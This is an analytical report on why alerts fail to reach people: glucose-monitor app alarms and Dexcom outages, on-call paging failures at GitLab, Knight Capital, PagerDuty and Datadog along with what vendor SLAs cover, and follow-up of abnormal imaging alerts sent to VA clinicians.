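System updates can also disrupt alarms, because a medical app may not yet support the new version. On Android 13, Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 app could lose its signal, and therefore its alarms, for long periods, according to Consumer Recalls USA's *Abbott Diabetes Care, Inc. recalls FreeStyle Libre 3 App*. The FDA advises users to turn off automatic updates and check the manufacturer's website before installing a new version. But some updates fix security flaws, so a user who turns off automatic updates and then forgets to check may leave their phone vulnerable for months.

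### What Apple and Google do with an urgent message

Alerts from a company's servers usually reach a phone as push notifications, which pass through Apple's or Google's messaging service. Both services have storage limits that can cause a waiting message to be discarded, and priority levels that affect how soon a message arrives. Apple sends notifications immediately by default, but a developer can choose a lower priority that takes the phone's battery into account. Google sends them at normal priority by default, and phones in power-saving mode receive these late. Phones enter that mode only when the screen is off, so a carer's phone is likely to be in it at night.

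A developer can easily set the wrong priority for an alert. The sample code in Firebase's *Set and manage Android message priority* sends a warning about a large credit card purchase at high priority on Android, but at Apple's battery-saving priority on iPhones. A developer who copied it for a glucose alert could delay the alert for family members with iPhones.

Google can also lower the priority later, based on seven days of behaviour for each installed copy of an app. It may demote messages that do not lead to visible notifications, and Firebase (2025) gives the example of a user who has blocked the app's notifications. A carer who unblocks them might therefore still get late alerts for a while.

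Firebase's *Non-collapsible and collapsible messages* explains that a newer notification message may also replace an older one that has not yet reached the phone. This is harmless if the newer message gives the current glucose level, but it could do harm if a reminder to change the sensor replaced a low alarm. Apple may deliver notifications out of order, so "back in range" could arrive before "low". Developers can set an expiry time to keep old alarms from arriving, but Apple does not guarantee to honour it.

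Apple lets approved apps send critical alerts. According to Apple's *UNNotificationInterruptionLevel.critical*, the phone always presents these immediately, lights up the screen and plays a sound, even if the user has muted the phone or turned on Do Not Disturb. The app also needs authorisation on the phone to play critical sounds, and Apple's *criticalAlertSetting* describes how the app can check for it. Critical alerts solve the problem of a muted phone, but they cannot help if the app never creates the alert or the alert never reaches the phone. The FDA also warns that connecting an audio device may change the volume of alerts, including critical ones.

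### Two faults in Dexcom's apps

Dexcom's G6 iPhone app let users schedule different alarm settings for certain hours, such as the night. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Dexcom G6 CGM App for iOS* (2020) describes a fault in which the low-glucose alarm did not work properly if the user turned on the schedule more than 30 days after installing the app. Anyone who turned it on sooner would have found nothing wrong, so testers using a fresh installation could have missed the fault. The app had 237,888 registered users, but only those who turned on the schedule after the first 30 days were at risk.

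From 19 November 2019, Dexcom sent its US users a daily message telling them to update, and it planned to block the faulty version from 6 December. Affected users then had to re-enter their alarm settings or accept the factory ones. The fix therefore created another way for users to end up with the wrong alarms, although the app notified them of the reset.

The newer G7 app had a fault in its alert for a broken sensor. According to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Dexcom G7 Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2025), the transmitter sent the app an error message when its hardware or firmware failed. The app should then have issued a "Sensor Failed" alert. Instead it ended the session, stopped reporting glucose and displayed a screen for starting a new sensor. The screen was accurate, but a sleeping user would not have seen it.

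The FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitor Apps Correction* also covers Dexcom's ONE+ app, which had the same fault. Dexcom notified customers on 24 July 2025 and blocked the old versions after 20 August. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class, although nobody had reported an injury or death. The FDA's record lists a quantity of 907,842, which measures how widely Dexcom had distributed the software, not how many sensors failed without an alert.

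An FDA record describes a similar fault in another iPhone glucose app, corrected in April 2026. Readings could queue up while the app was in the background and then replay one after another when the user opened it, much as alerts had waited on the nurses' phones in Sacramento. Users could miss low glucose or base a treatment decision on an old reading.

### The 2019 outage of Dexcom's service for carers

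Follow stopped working around midnight Eastern time on Friday 29 November 2019. That night the blood sugar of a ten-year-old boy in Connecticut fell dangerously low, and his mother's phone gave no alert. O'Connor (2019) reported in the *New York Times* that the boy's six-year-old brother heard him moaning at about five in the morning and screamed for help. Their parents brought his blood sugar back up with apple juice and sweets.

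The monitors still worked for the people wearing them. Carers should also have been protected by Follow's "no data" notification, which works like a heartbeat check, warning them when readings stop arriving. But *Parents of Children With Diabetes Are Furious Following the Blackout* (Mukherjee, 2019) quotes one parent who received no such notification between 1 a.m. and 6 a.m. If the overloaded servers also sent that notification, the same failure would have blocked both the readings and the warning. A timer on the carer's phone would have avoided this problem, provided the phone let the app keep running.

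Dexcom told users about the outage at around 11 a.m. Eastern, roughly 11 hours after it began, Becker's Hospital Review reported. Jake Leach, the company's technology chief, told CNBC that Dexcom had noticed the problem right away but had not realised how widespread it was. He said that Dexcom could not use its messaging feature to tell users that the alert system was down, so it had to use Facebook (interview reprinted in Awesome Capital's *Dexcom*, 2019). Yet 11 days earlier, Dexcom had sent its message about the faulty low alarm to all US users of the G6 app. That message may not have reached carers, who used a separate app, but it would have reached many of the parents' children.

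Some users tried deleting and reinstalling the app, then could not log in. On Sunday afternoon, about 41 hours into the outage, Dexcom warned users on Facebook not to delete the app. Deleting an app can also make the phone's address for push notifications inactive, and 9to5Mac (2023) lists an inactive address as one reason Apple discards a notification.

Dexcom announced late on Monday 2 December that service was "near normal", but it was briefly disrupted again early on Tuesday, according to MedTech Dive (2019). A spokesman told Pedersen (2019) on Wednesday afternoon that Follow was back to full service. The main outage therefore lasted almost three days, and full recovery took about four and a half.

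Dexcom at first attributed the outage to a server overload, in which an unexpected problem had created a huge backlog, and said it had not released any update that could have caused the outage. On 13 December its chief executive, Kevin Sayer, said that Dexcom had moved the service to a new cloud provider earlier that year, and that components it had added but not configured properly had failed. Both accounts could be true if the bad configuration had caused no visible trouble for months. Sayer called the hours of silence "unacceptable" and promised in-app messages and a web page showing the state of the service, MedTech Dive reported.

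Some families already ran Nightscout, an open-source system for following glucose readings, as a backup. This works best if Nightscout gets its readings directly from the user's phone. Some families set it up to collect them from Dexcom's servers, so one server outage can stop both Nightscout and Dexcom's own service.

Dexcom now reports outages on a status page, but a parent has to be awake to read it. Pingoru's *Dexcom incident* (2025) reproduces an entry, labeled "minor", about an interruption to Follow's push notifications on 5 December 2025. The interruption began at 4:26 a.m. Eastern and lasted 2 hours and 24 minutes. Companies that alert software engineers also have outages, but their customers can more easily arrange for a second person to be awake.

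### How often people miss glucose alarms

The FDA's warning gives no count of missed alarms. It draws on adverse event reports, in which users, manufacturers and others describe suspected problems with a device. These reports are good at revealing that a fault exists. A rate requires two numbers that they don't supply:

share of alarms missed = alarms that should have reached someone but did not ÷ all alarms that should have reached someone

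Reports do not reliably measure the first number. Someone who sleeps through an alarm that failed to sound and wakes with normal blood sugar has no reason to report anything, while another person may blame the phone for an alarm that did sound. The reports do not include the second number.

Suppose a million users each have 100 important alarms a year, and the FDA receives 1,000 reports of missed ones. The number of reports alone can't establish how often alarms are missed, because the rate would be one in 100,000 if people report every missed alarm but one in 100 if they report only one in 1,000. Reports may also increase after a warning like the FDA's, which asks people to send them, even if the phones have not become worse.

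Delivery statistics don't show how often alarms reach users, because local alarms don't pass through Apple's or Google's servers, and Google's figures omit some notifications that its own software displays on an app's behalf. To measure that rate, a manufacturer would have to compare every reading beyond a limit with the app's record of the alarm and the user's response. There appears to be no such published comparison for phone apps.

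The closest evidence is about alarms that did sound. Buckingham and colleagues (2005), in *Response to Nocturnal Alarms Using a Real-Time Glucose Sensor*, observed children and teenagers who slept with an early wrist-worn monitor. The participants woke to 29% of individual alarms and 66% of alarm events, each of which could include several alarms. The device is obsolete, so the percentages don't apply to phones, but they show why parents want their own alarm.

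### Whether imperfect alarms still help

Trials provide strong evidence that glucose monitors with alarms prevent dangerous lows. In the HypoDE trial, Heinemann and colleagues (2018) studied adults with type 1 diabetes who had trouble sensing lows or had recently had severe ones. Low-glucose events fell from 10.8 to 3.5 per 28 days among those who received a monitor, but barely changed among those who continued to test their blood with a meter. The monitor also displayed readings and trends, so the reduction cannot be attributed to the alarms alone.

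The ALERTT1 trial (Visser et al., 2021) comes closer to isolating the effect of the alarms. All 254 participants had been using a sensor that they had to scan and that had no alarms. Half switched to a Dexcom monitor with alarms. After six months, those who switched spent about 7 minutes a day (0.47% of their time) at very low glucose levels, compared with about 12 minutes (0.84%) for the others. Three of them had a severe low, compared with 13 in the other group. Dexcom funded both trials, but the differences are large.

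These results already include the harm from any alarms that participants missed, so unreliable phones are a weak argument for going without a monitor. But an average benefit doesn't rule out harm to a child whose parent relies on the phone's alarm and has stopped getting up to check.

### Whether a monthly check is enough

The FDA tells users to check their alarm settings at least once a month, and to confirm that they can hear alarms after a system update or after connecting a new accessory. The second check is more useful because it comes soon after the changes most likely to cause trouble. If a setting goes wrong at a random time, the fault lasts 15 days on average when the user checks every 30 days, and three and a half days when the user checks weekly.

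A check at midday can also miss a focus mode that turns on at bedtime. Checking the settings would not have exposed the G6 fault, since the user had switched on the alarm and the schedule as intended. The G7 fault appeared only when a transmitter failed, and the 2019 outage was on Dexcom's servers. A user can do a better test by making an alarm sound at night with the phone in its usual place, for instance by briefly setting the high limit below the current reading. This would not test the low alarm, and the user has to remember to restore the limit.

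Manufacturers are better placed than users to do much of this checking. An iPhone app can read whether it has permission to play critical sounds, so it could warn the user soon after that permission is lost, rather than leaving the user to discover it at a monthly check. The FDA says it is working with manufacturers on continuous testing of phone and app settings, which is more promising than expecting people who already manage a demanding disease to remember the checks.

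For alarms at night, a dedicated receiver beside the bed avoids most of the phone's settings and updates, but it also needs testing. According to In Compliance Magazine, Dexcom recalled 263,520 receivers in 2016 because their alarms might not sound, and it told customers to test the audio.

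## On-call alerts for software: GitLab, PagerDuty and Datadog

Engineers who run websites and other online services take turns being on call, when a warning may wake them at any hour. Like the parents of a child with diabetes, they rely on a phone beside the bed, but their warnings usually pass through several companies' systems first. Some of these companies publish detailed accounts of their failures, so readers can trace where the warnings stopped.

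### From a metric to an engineer's phone

Suppose an online shop's payments start failing at three in the morning. The shop's servers send a metric, such as the share of payments that fail each minute, to a monitoring service like Datadog. A monitoring rule compares the metric with a limit, perhaps 5%. If the metric stays above the limit for, say, five minutes, the service sends a message called an event to an alerting company such as PagerDuty.

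PagerDuty opens an incident, looks up who is on call and notifies that person through a phone company, a text or email provider, or Apple's or Google's notification service. The engineer acknowledges the incident on their phone. If nobody does so in time, PagerDuty can escalate it to a colleague. By then the warning has passed through at least four organisations, none of which can see the whole chain.

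Many routine programs email a group of staff when something goes wrong, instead of using an on-call alert system. These emails take little work to set up and are easy to forget about.

### The emails that GitLab never received

GitLab runs GitLab.com, where programmers store code and discuss their work. On the evening of 31 January 2017, GitLab's main database stopped copying its data to a standby server. An engineer trying to restart the copying deleted the database files on the wrong server. The engineer noticed within a second or two, but about 300 gigabytes were already gone, and the team had wiped the standby earlier. When the engineers looked for the daily backup, the online storage meant to hold it was empty.

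GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) traces the empty storage to a version mismatch. The database ran version 9.6 of its software, but the backup job used a tool from version 9.2, which stopped with an error. GitLab's installation package chose the tool's version by looking for the database's files. The backup job ran on another server without those files, so the package defaulted to the older version.

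The backup job sent an email whenever it failed. But GitLab used DMARC, a form of mail authentication that lets a receiving server reject messages when it cannot confirm that they come from the sender's stated domain. GitLab had not set this up for emails from scheduled jobs, so the receiving server rejected them, and the job had no other way to report an error.

GitLab's on-call system was working that night and paged engineers when the copying to the standby fell too far behind, according to the company's first account of the incident (GitLab, 2017). A failed backup is less urgent and can wait until morning, so email is a reasonable way to report it. But with the emails rejected, no warning of the backup failure reached anyone. How long backups had been failing is unknown because GitLab did not give the date of its last good backup.

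The company restored the site from a copy that an engineer had made about six hours earlier for an unrelated test. Without that copy, it would have lost almost 24 hours of data. GitLab.com was down for about 18 hours and lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts, but the stored code survived.

The missing alerts also weakened GitLab's other protections. Its engineers had not turned on disk snapshots for the database servers because they assumed the other backups were sufficient, and nobody was responsible for testing whether a backup could restore the database.

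GitLab afterwards set up a public dashboard for its backups and planned automatic recovery tests. The age of the latest backup is a more reliable signal than an error email because, much like an external heartbeat, it works even if the backup job cannot report anything. An old backup does not always mean a failure, though. Ten days after the incident, the latest backup was three days old because GitLab had deliberately paused the job while it rebuilt the standby servers.

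### Knight Capital's 97 unread emails

At Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, the emails arrived but nobody acted on them. On 1 August 2012, the firm lost more than $460 million after a software error flooded the stock market with orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described these events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of the findings.

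In the preceding days, a technician had installed new trading code on seven of eight servers and missed the eighth. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on.

From about 8:01 that morning, some early orders caused a Knight system to email a group of staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them.

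When the market opened, the eighth server kept sending customers' orders to the market after they were complete. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 orders into more than 4 million trades, which eventually cost it roughly $10 million per minute. Senior staff saw a large position building up at the opening, but their risk monitor produced no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, which staff had to memorize. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well. The emails named the function responsible, but nobody used them to diagnose the fault.

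The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the loss if it had made the emails part of its monitoring. This is plausible but far from certain, because "Power Peg disabled" could have reassured anyone who knew that Knight had retired the function. The SEC also doesn't say how many similar emails the staff received on an ordinary morning. If there were hundreds, the staff had good reason to ignore them before that day.

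Still, a function that had been out of use for nine years had produced 97 errors in an hour and a half. Software can spot that more easily than a person reading emails one at a time. A rule that paged an engineer after, say, ten identical errors would have left most of the 89 minutes before the market opened to investigate. The SEC also noted that Knight had no check comparing the orders leaving the system with those entering it. A similar count could have exposed the missing heart recordings at iRhythm and Philips.

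### How one coding error overloaded PagerDuty

Companies pay an alerting service so that important warnings do not end up in an unread inbox. Thousands of warnings then depend on that service for delivery. On 28 August 2025, PagerDuty had two outages, both caused by a feature unrelated to sending alerts.

Programs inside PagerDuty pass messages to one another through Kafka, a queueing system. Kafka's servers keep a record in memory of each producer, a program that puts messages into the queue. PagerDuty was introducing a feature to record how customers' software used its API, the interface for sending it requests. The feature should have used one producer for all its messages, but a coding error made it create a new one for every request. According to PagerDuty's *August 28 Kafka Outages* (2025), this added almost 4.2 million producers an hour at the peak, 84 times the usual number.

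PagerDuty had released the feature gradually, as a normal precaution, to 1% of traffic on 21 August, then to 5% and 25% on 27 August. The brokers' memory filled slowly enough that the early stages seemed harmless. At 03:53 UTC on 28 August one broker failed, and the failure spread to the rest.

The engineers first suspected faulty hardware and removed the broker. When other brokers also ran out of memory, the engineers doubled the memory available to each one and restarted them in turn. This stabilised Kafka, and PagerDuty restored all its services by 10:10. The engineers planned to look for the cause during working hours.

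Meanwhile, the team that owned the new feature did not know it had caused the outage. The system looked stable, so the team raised the feature's share of traffic from 25% to 75%. The extra producers filled the doubled memory within about two hours, and the second outage began at 16:38. This time the engineers recognised the problem, limited most of the effect on customers to about 50 minutes and withdrew the feature.

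### Why PagerDuty could say it dropped no notifications

PagerDuty reported that it rejected about 95% of incoming events at the peak of the incident, with rejections lasting 38 minutes, but that it did not completely drop any notifications. Both statements can be true because PagerDuty creates a notification only after accepting an event.

Suppose monitoring services sent PagerDuty 1,000 events at the peak. PagerDuty would have rejected about 950 and accepted 50. If each of those 50 led to a notification, however late, PagerDuty dropped none of the events it accepted, even though it had rejected about 95% of the warnings.

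When PagerDuty refused an event, it returned an error code to the sending program, which could try again, but the engineer got no sign of the refusal. If a program makes four attempts in quick succession, and each has a 95% chance of refusal, there is about an 81% chance (0.95⁴) that all four fail. A program that kept trying for an hour would probably have succeeded, but the warning would have come an hour late. PagerDuty did not publish how many refused events were eventually accepted.

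Events that PagerDuty accepted were much safer, because it saved the resulting messages in a database until Kafka could take them. This prevented losses but created a long backlog. During a 209-minute period, about 23% of notifications were at least five minutes late. Around 6% of users could not acknowledge or resolve incidents in the mobile app, so some incidents may have escalated to a colleague even though an engineer was already working on them.

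Customers had reason to describe the outage differently. Pingoru's *PagerDuty outage prevented Trigger and SLO notifications* (2025) reports that Honeycomb, another monitoring company, told its users the outage had "prevented" some notifications from reaching them. PagerDuty had never had a notification to drop, but that made no difference to someone waiting for a page from Honeycomb.

### The warnings about PagerDuty's own outage

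PagerDuty's engineers also had trouble with their own alerts. Of the 19 high-urgency pages they received during the incident, 18 were about webhooks, the automatic messages that PagerDuty sends to other software. PagerDuty says this caused its staff to miss important signals of errors in its core API. The pages about delayed webhooks had the same urgency as one about refusing customers' events. Long-term alarm fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because 19 pages are few compared with the alarms on a hospital ward.

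Customers could normally have learned of the problem from PagerDuty's public status page. Staff were drafting updates, but the software that published them relied on the same internal messaging that had failed, so the updates waited in a queue. PagerDuty's account gives the delay as about 100 minutes in one place and two hours in another. During that time, customers who weren't receiving alerts could not find out why from the status page.

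PagerDuty says it has since removed this dependency, and it planned to practise publishing updates by hand every month. But the automatic route failed again on 27 November 2026, when it delayed posts to customers' status pages and PagerDuty advised customers to post manually, according to outages.live's *PagerDuty* (2026).

### Many customers behind one vendor

PagerDuty's outages also affected companies that sell monitoring and incident management tools. Datadog's notifications to PagerDuty ran late for almost four and a half hours, according to Pingoru's *Pagerduty Monitor Notifications Delayed* (2025). The second outage caused errors at incident.io, which, like PagerDuty, sells tools for managing incidents, according to its *Intermittent errors from PagerDuty* (2025). Two minutes after the second outage began, Honeycomb published a notice telling users that notifications were working normally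 again. The notice came about ten hours after the time it gave for the end of the disruption.

A company might use two monitoring services so that one can catch what the other misses. If both send their events to PagerDuty, a failure there can block alerts from both, which makes it a common-cause failure. Escalation inside PagerDuty also gives little protection, because the second engineer's notification depends on the same queues as the first. It would be more useful for the monitoring service to text an engineer directly when PagerDuty rejects an event or doesn't confirm that someone has acknowledged it.

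Companies would not necessarily do better to build their own alerting systems. A specialist vendor has staff who watch the service around the clock, and more than a third of PagerDuty's engineers and customer-facing teams joined the response. An in-house system might fail more often and take longer to repair, but its failures would affect only one company, while a fault at a large vendor can block many companies' warnings at once.

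Such trouble is not rare, though most published figures are poor measures of lost warnings. Pingoru's *PagerDuty Outage History* (2026) lists 27 incidents between April and 22 October 2026. At least one incident was open for 190 of the 744 hours in July, but a notice can stay open for days over a fault that delays no alerts. The incident on 19 October was more serious and involved delays across the platform for an hour and 46 minutes. The severity labels are little help in identifying the serious incidents. Pingoru's *PagerDuty* (2026) labels an incident on 27 September "minor", although events and notifications may have been late for every customer in PagerDuty's US region.

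### The alerts that Datadog discarded

Alerts can also fail one step earlier, at the monitoring service. On 10 April 2026, from about 9:42 to 10:38 a.m. Eastern time, Datadog failed to deliver notifications to PagerDuty, Slack (a workplace messaging app) and at least nine other services. Datadog's *Notifications to Pagerduty, VictorOps, Slack, Webhook, Microsoft Teams and OpsGenie* (2026) explains that Datadog lost no monitoring data and that the rules it uses to detect customers' problems ran normally throughout.

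A check that the rules were running would therefore have found nothing wrong. Two months earlier, the rules themselves had run late, according to Datadog's *Delays in Monitor Evaluations* (2026). A test of the delivery route could have passed then, even though the rules had not yet produced the warnings. Only a test that starts with a metric and ends at a phone would cover both faults.

Datadog posted its first public notice of the April failure at 10:54, 72 minutes after the failure began and, by Datadog's later account, 16 minutes after it ended. Customers waited longer on 26 March, when notifications started running late at 12:00 UTC. Datadog's *Delayed Monitors Notifications* (2026) has its first entry at 14:24, 144 minutes later, and the all-clear at 19:56.

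After the April failure, Datadog replayed most of the delayed notifications, but not those queued for PagerDuty and Slack, which it judged "no longer actionable". As late as 4:13 p.m., it told customers that Slack messages were "still catching up". At 4:59 p.m., more than six hours after delivery had recovered, it announced that it would not send them.

There is a good case for discarding old pages. An engineer who receives dozens at once has to work out which problems still exist, since many will have cleared without help, and a new emergency could be among them. PagerDuty's customers had this problem in August 2025, when late alerts arrived as the company worked through "the backlog of stale messages". Messages to a ticketing system such as Jira are still useful when late, because they create a record that staff can read the next day, and Datadog did replay those.

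But someone may still need to act on an old page. If a shop's payments failed at 10:00 and were still failing at 10:38, the page was as useful as ever. Many monitoring rules send a message only when a problem starts, so a shop with such a rule might not have received another. The customer can also judge better than Datadog which pages need action, since a fault that cleared after ten minutes may have left half-finished payments for someone to repair.

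Datadog could have avoided most of this dilemma because it still had the monitoring data. Suppose 400 pages were waiting when delivery recovered, and 380 of the problems had cleared. Replaying them all would send 380 pages about problems that were over, and discarding them all would hide the 20 that continued. Datadog could instead check each rule again, send 20 new pages marked with the time each problem began, and put the other 380 in a list for the morning. Datadog did not say whether it sent new pages for problems that were still open.

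### What availability promises cover

Vendors' contracts promise reliability, often with a figure such as 99.9%. The figure matters less than which events start and end the measured time.

For incidents that the customer has marked as high urgency, PagerDuty promises to deliver 99.9% of first notifications in any month within five minutes. The five minutes start when PagerDuty receives the event and end when its logs show that it has handed the notification to a phone company or another provider. In an older contract, PagerDuty explicitly defined a successful attempt as one it had made, "but not actual receipt or acknowledgement of delivery". For a telephone call, the evidence of a successful attempt was PagerDuty's own request to the phone provider.

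Other vendors define availability differently. Atlassian's *Service Level Agreement* counted its alerting service, Opsgenie, as unavailable when it could not process alerts and send notifications within five minutes of receiving them. LogicMonitor's *Service Level Terms (SLA)* requires only that its alerting can "generate and attempt delivery". Splunk counts its On-Call service as available if customers can log in and manage incident data, even though it might be sending no alerts. Datadog's *Master Subscription Agreement* (2023) promises 99.8% availability, and in a later version of its definitions Datadog explains "available" as "available for access".

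| Service | Monthly promise | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| PagerDuty | 99.9% of first urgent notifications | Handing over the notification within five minutes of receiving the event |
| LogicMonitor | 99.9% of the time (43 minutes of failure in 30 days) | Accepting data, generating alerts and attempting delivery, and customers' logins |
| Datadog | 99.8% of the time (86 minutes) | Access to the service |
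| Splunk On-Call | 99% of the time (7.2 hours) | Logging in and managing incident data |

PagerDuty's promise is averaged over a month, so a few hours of late notifications may barely breach it. If a customer's notifications were spread evenly over August 2025, and 23% of them were late during a 209-minute period, that would be equivalent to losing 48 of the month's 44,640 minutes. This is 0.108%, just over the 0.1% that the promise allows. The refused events probably do not count, because delays are measured from when PagerDuty receives an event. If they did count, and PagerDuty had refused 95% of events for the full 38 minutes, they would add another 0.08%.

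It is fair for PagerDuty to exclude failures caused by a muted phone or a mobile network, since it controls neither. Leaving out events that PagerDuty itself refused is harder to defend, because it controls the system that receives them. The older contract also excluded failures during a surge in which a customer's alerts exceeded their usual level by more than 1,000%. A customer with a large outage would need the service most during such a surge. The current contract does not list that exclusion.

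Datadog's remedy is weaker. Under the 2023 contract, a customer could end its order and get a partial refund if availability fell below 99.8% in two consecutive months. If those terms applied in 2026 and delivery trouble counted as unavailability, the delays of nearly eight hours in March would have put that month below 99.8%, but the 56 minutes in April would have been within the 86 allowed. Without other outages, the customer could not have ended its order under this term. Under the "available for access" definition, it is possible that neither failure would have counted.

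Each vendor also guarantees only its own step in delivering an alert. Twilio (2025), which places calls and sends texts for other companies' software, bases its guarantee on its API's availability and its rate of successful connections. Every vendor in a chain could meet its own target while the customer's warnings arrived at a lower rate than any of those targets, and no vendor owes the customer anything for the combined result.

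When PagerDuty breaks a promise, the customer may receive a credit of 10% of that month's fees, or at most 30% if it breaks several for separate reasons. This is small compared with hours of lost sales because an alert didn't wake anyone. The customer has to request the credit in writing within 15 days of the end of the month, with evidence that the failure affected them, so someone who never learned that an alert had gone missing is unlikely to apply.

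## Abnormal test results sent to doctors' electronic inboxes

Reports of missed glucose alarms cannot give a failure rate because they don't count the alarms that should have reached someone. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has such a count for abnormal test results, because its records system logs the alerts and whether a clinician opened them. Hardeep Singh, a physician at the VA medical centre in Houston, and his colleagues used these logs to follow every alert sent over several months, including those nobody had complained about.

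### From the scan to the inbox

Software can flag many laboratory results by comparing a number with a limit, but a scan needs a person's judgement. *Communication Outcomes of Critical Imaging Results in a Computerized Notification System* (Singh, Arora and colleagues, 2007) describes how radiologists in Houston added a code to each report. Three codes created an alert: those for a major new abnormality, other new abnormalities such as tuberculosis, and a suspected new cancer. Radiologists telephoned about life-threatening findings.

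The alert appeared in a window that opened whenever the clinician who had ordered the scan logged on or switched to another patient's record. Clicking the alert opened the report and removed the alert from the window. Clinicians could ignore the window, and an unopened alert disappeared after two weeks.

If a trainee, a specialist or a stand-in had ordered the scan, the Houston system alerted both that person and the patient's primary care clinician at the same time. At the Sacramento hospital, a heart alarm went to a second person only when the first did not accept it.

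### What happened to 1,196 alerts

The main study is *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (Singh, Thomas and colleagues, 2009). Between November 2007 and June 2008, the Houston centre and its five satellite clinics performed 123,638 outpatient scans and X-rays, which generated 1,196 alerts. An alert counted as acknowledged if any recipient opened it within two weeks. A reviewer who did not know which alerts had been opened then searched each patient's record for a response, such as a call to the patient or an order for another test. If the record showed no response, the researchers usually telephoned the clinician to ask.

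Clinicians left 217 alerts (18.1%) unopened. Four weeks after the alert, 92 patients (7.7%) had received no follow-up.

| Alerts | Number | No follow-up within four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 979 | 71 (7.3%) |
| Not opened | 217 | 21 (9.7%) |
| Sent to one clinician | 589 | 39 (6.6%) |
| Sent to two clinicians | 607 | 53 (8.7%) |
| No telephone call or hospital admission | 745 | 84 (11.3%) |
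| Radiologist also telephoned, no admission | 206 | 3 (1.5%) |
| Patient later admitted to hospital | 245 | 5 (2.0%) |

Overall, 7.7% of alerts led to no timely follow-up, but this figure makes the inbox look more reliable than it was, because it includes patients whose clinicians also received a call from a radiologist and patients who were admitted to hospital. For the remaining patients, the figure was about one alert in nine. The calls don't fully explain the difference, since radiologists probably called about the most urgent findings, which clinicians would have acted on sooner anyway.

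Of the 92 missed results, 26 led to a new diagnosis within nine months, including 11 cancers. The researchers had intervened by calling, so these figures cannot show how much harm the patients would otherwise have suffered.

### Why opening an alert was not enough

Clinicians had opened 71 of the 92 alerts that got no timely follow-up. One click opened an alert and removed the reminder, before the clinician had ordered anything. A doctor who opened an alert between appointments, meaning to deal with it later, had to remember to do so without a reminder.

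Of the 217 unopened alerts, 196 still got follow-up, so a lack of acknowledgement was also misleading. Clinicians could read a report in the patient's record or hear about it from a colleague without opening the alert. Trainees left 49% of their alerts unopened, but they worked in the outpatient clinic for at most one day every two weeks, so an alert could disappear after a single clinic day. Other doctors often dealt with the result instead.

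The 2007 study by Singh and colleagues looked for missing follow-up only among unopened alerts. It found 45 cases among 1,017 alerts, or 4.4%. In 2009, the same method would have found 21 missed results and overlooked the other 71. The two sets of alerts may not be directly comparable, since radiologists flagged 4.9% of studies in the earlier period and only 1% in the later one.

Doctors also received so many messages that alerts were easier to forget. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, summarises a 2013 survey in which VA primary care doctors reported a mean of 63 alerts a day. Most said this was more than they could manage. That rate amounts to roughly 10,000 alerts per doctor in eight months. In the same length of time, the Houston system sent about 1,800 copies of its critical imaging alerts to more than 500 clinicians, fewer than four each on average. Primary care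 doctors probably got more than the average, but these alerts would still have been a tiny share of their messages.

### Whether each clinician leaves the result to the other

In Houston, 24% of alerts about abnormal results went unopened when they were sent to two clinicians, compared with 12% when they were sent to one. If both recipients had opened alerts independently and as often as a sole recipient, only about 1.5% would have gone unopened.

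The trainees' infrequent presence in clinic cannot fully explain this. Both recipients left 24% of these alerts unopened, so the primary care clinicians must have left at least 24% of their copies unopened, twice the rate for sole recipients. They evidently paid less attention to results of tests that someone else had ordered.

It is less clear that having two recipients harmed follow-up. The rates of missing follow-up were 8.7% for two recipients and 6.6% for one, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.17). Singh and colleagues found a statistically significant effect only after adjusting for other differences between the alerts. The odds of missing follow-up were then 1.99 times as high with two recipients (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 3.48), compared with about 1.35 times before adjustment. Adjustment may have been right, because emergency doctors' alerts also went to primary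 care clinicians and only 3% of those alerts lacked follow-up, which could have hidden a problem with other two-recipient alerts. But a result that depends so much on the adjustment needs confirmation.

The researchers suggest that each clinician may have assumed the other would act. Seven of the clinicians they telephoned said, without being asked, that someone else was responsible. In interviews with 37 primary care doctors, *Delayed or failure to follow-up abnormal breast cancer screening mammograms* (2021) also found confusion about who was responsible when several services shared a patient's care.

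This explanation probably accounts for some of the failures, but not most. In 39 of the 92 cases, the system had alerted only one clinician. If alerts sent to two clinicians had failed at the same rate as alerts sent to one, there would have been about 13 fewer missed results. Using the adjusted odds ratio instead gives about 26, which is still less than a third of the 92.

An observational study also cannot rule out that differences between the patients or clinicians, rather than the second copy, explain the result. The system sent two alerts only when someone other than the regular primary care clinician had ordered the test. That person might have seen the patient once and not expected to see them again. The researchers could adjust for recorded differences such as specialty, but not for how well the clinician knew the patient. A trial could settle the question by randomly assigning whether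 both recipients of an alert see who is responsible.

Dropping the second copy would be a mistake on this evidence, because an alternate clinician was the first to respond to 52 of the unopened alerts in the 2007 study. Singh and colleagues instead recommended that every institution decide who must act on a result and make that rule known.

### Reminders, tracking and later measurements

The Houston researchers' telephone calls also served as reminders. Within a week of the first call, clinicians had taken the appropriate action in 46 of the 92 cases. Some would have acted anyway, and there was no comparison group to show how many. In the other 46 cases, clinicians had still not acted even after a colleague told them about the result.

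Singh and colleagues also proposed keeping each alert on the screen until the clinician signed a statement of what they had done. This would fix the problem of disappearing reminders, but it would lengthen the list unless the hospital removed unnecessary alerts, which the researchers also recommended.

Another approach is to track the patient instead of the message. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays* (2020) examined the VA's own investigations of delayed diagnoses. In five cases, a tracking system eventually caught the missed result. In one of these, a nurse found a positive stool test in a registry. But tracking can fail in the same ways as the original alert. In one case, staff had not entered a melanoma in the biopsy tracking system, and in another, the software that recalled patients for colonoscopies malfunctioned.

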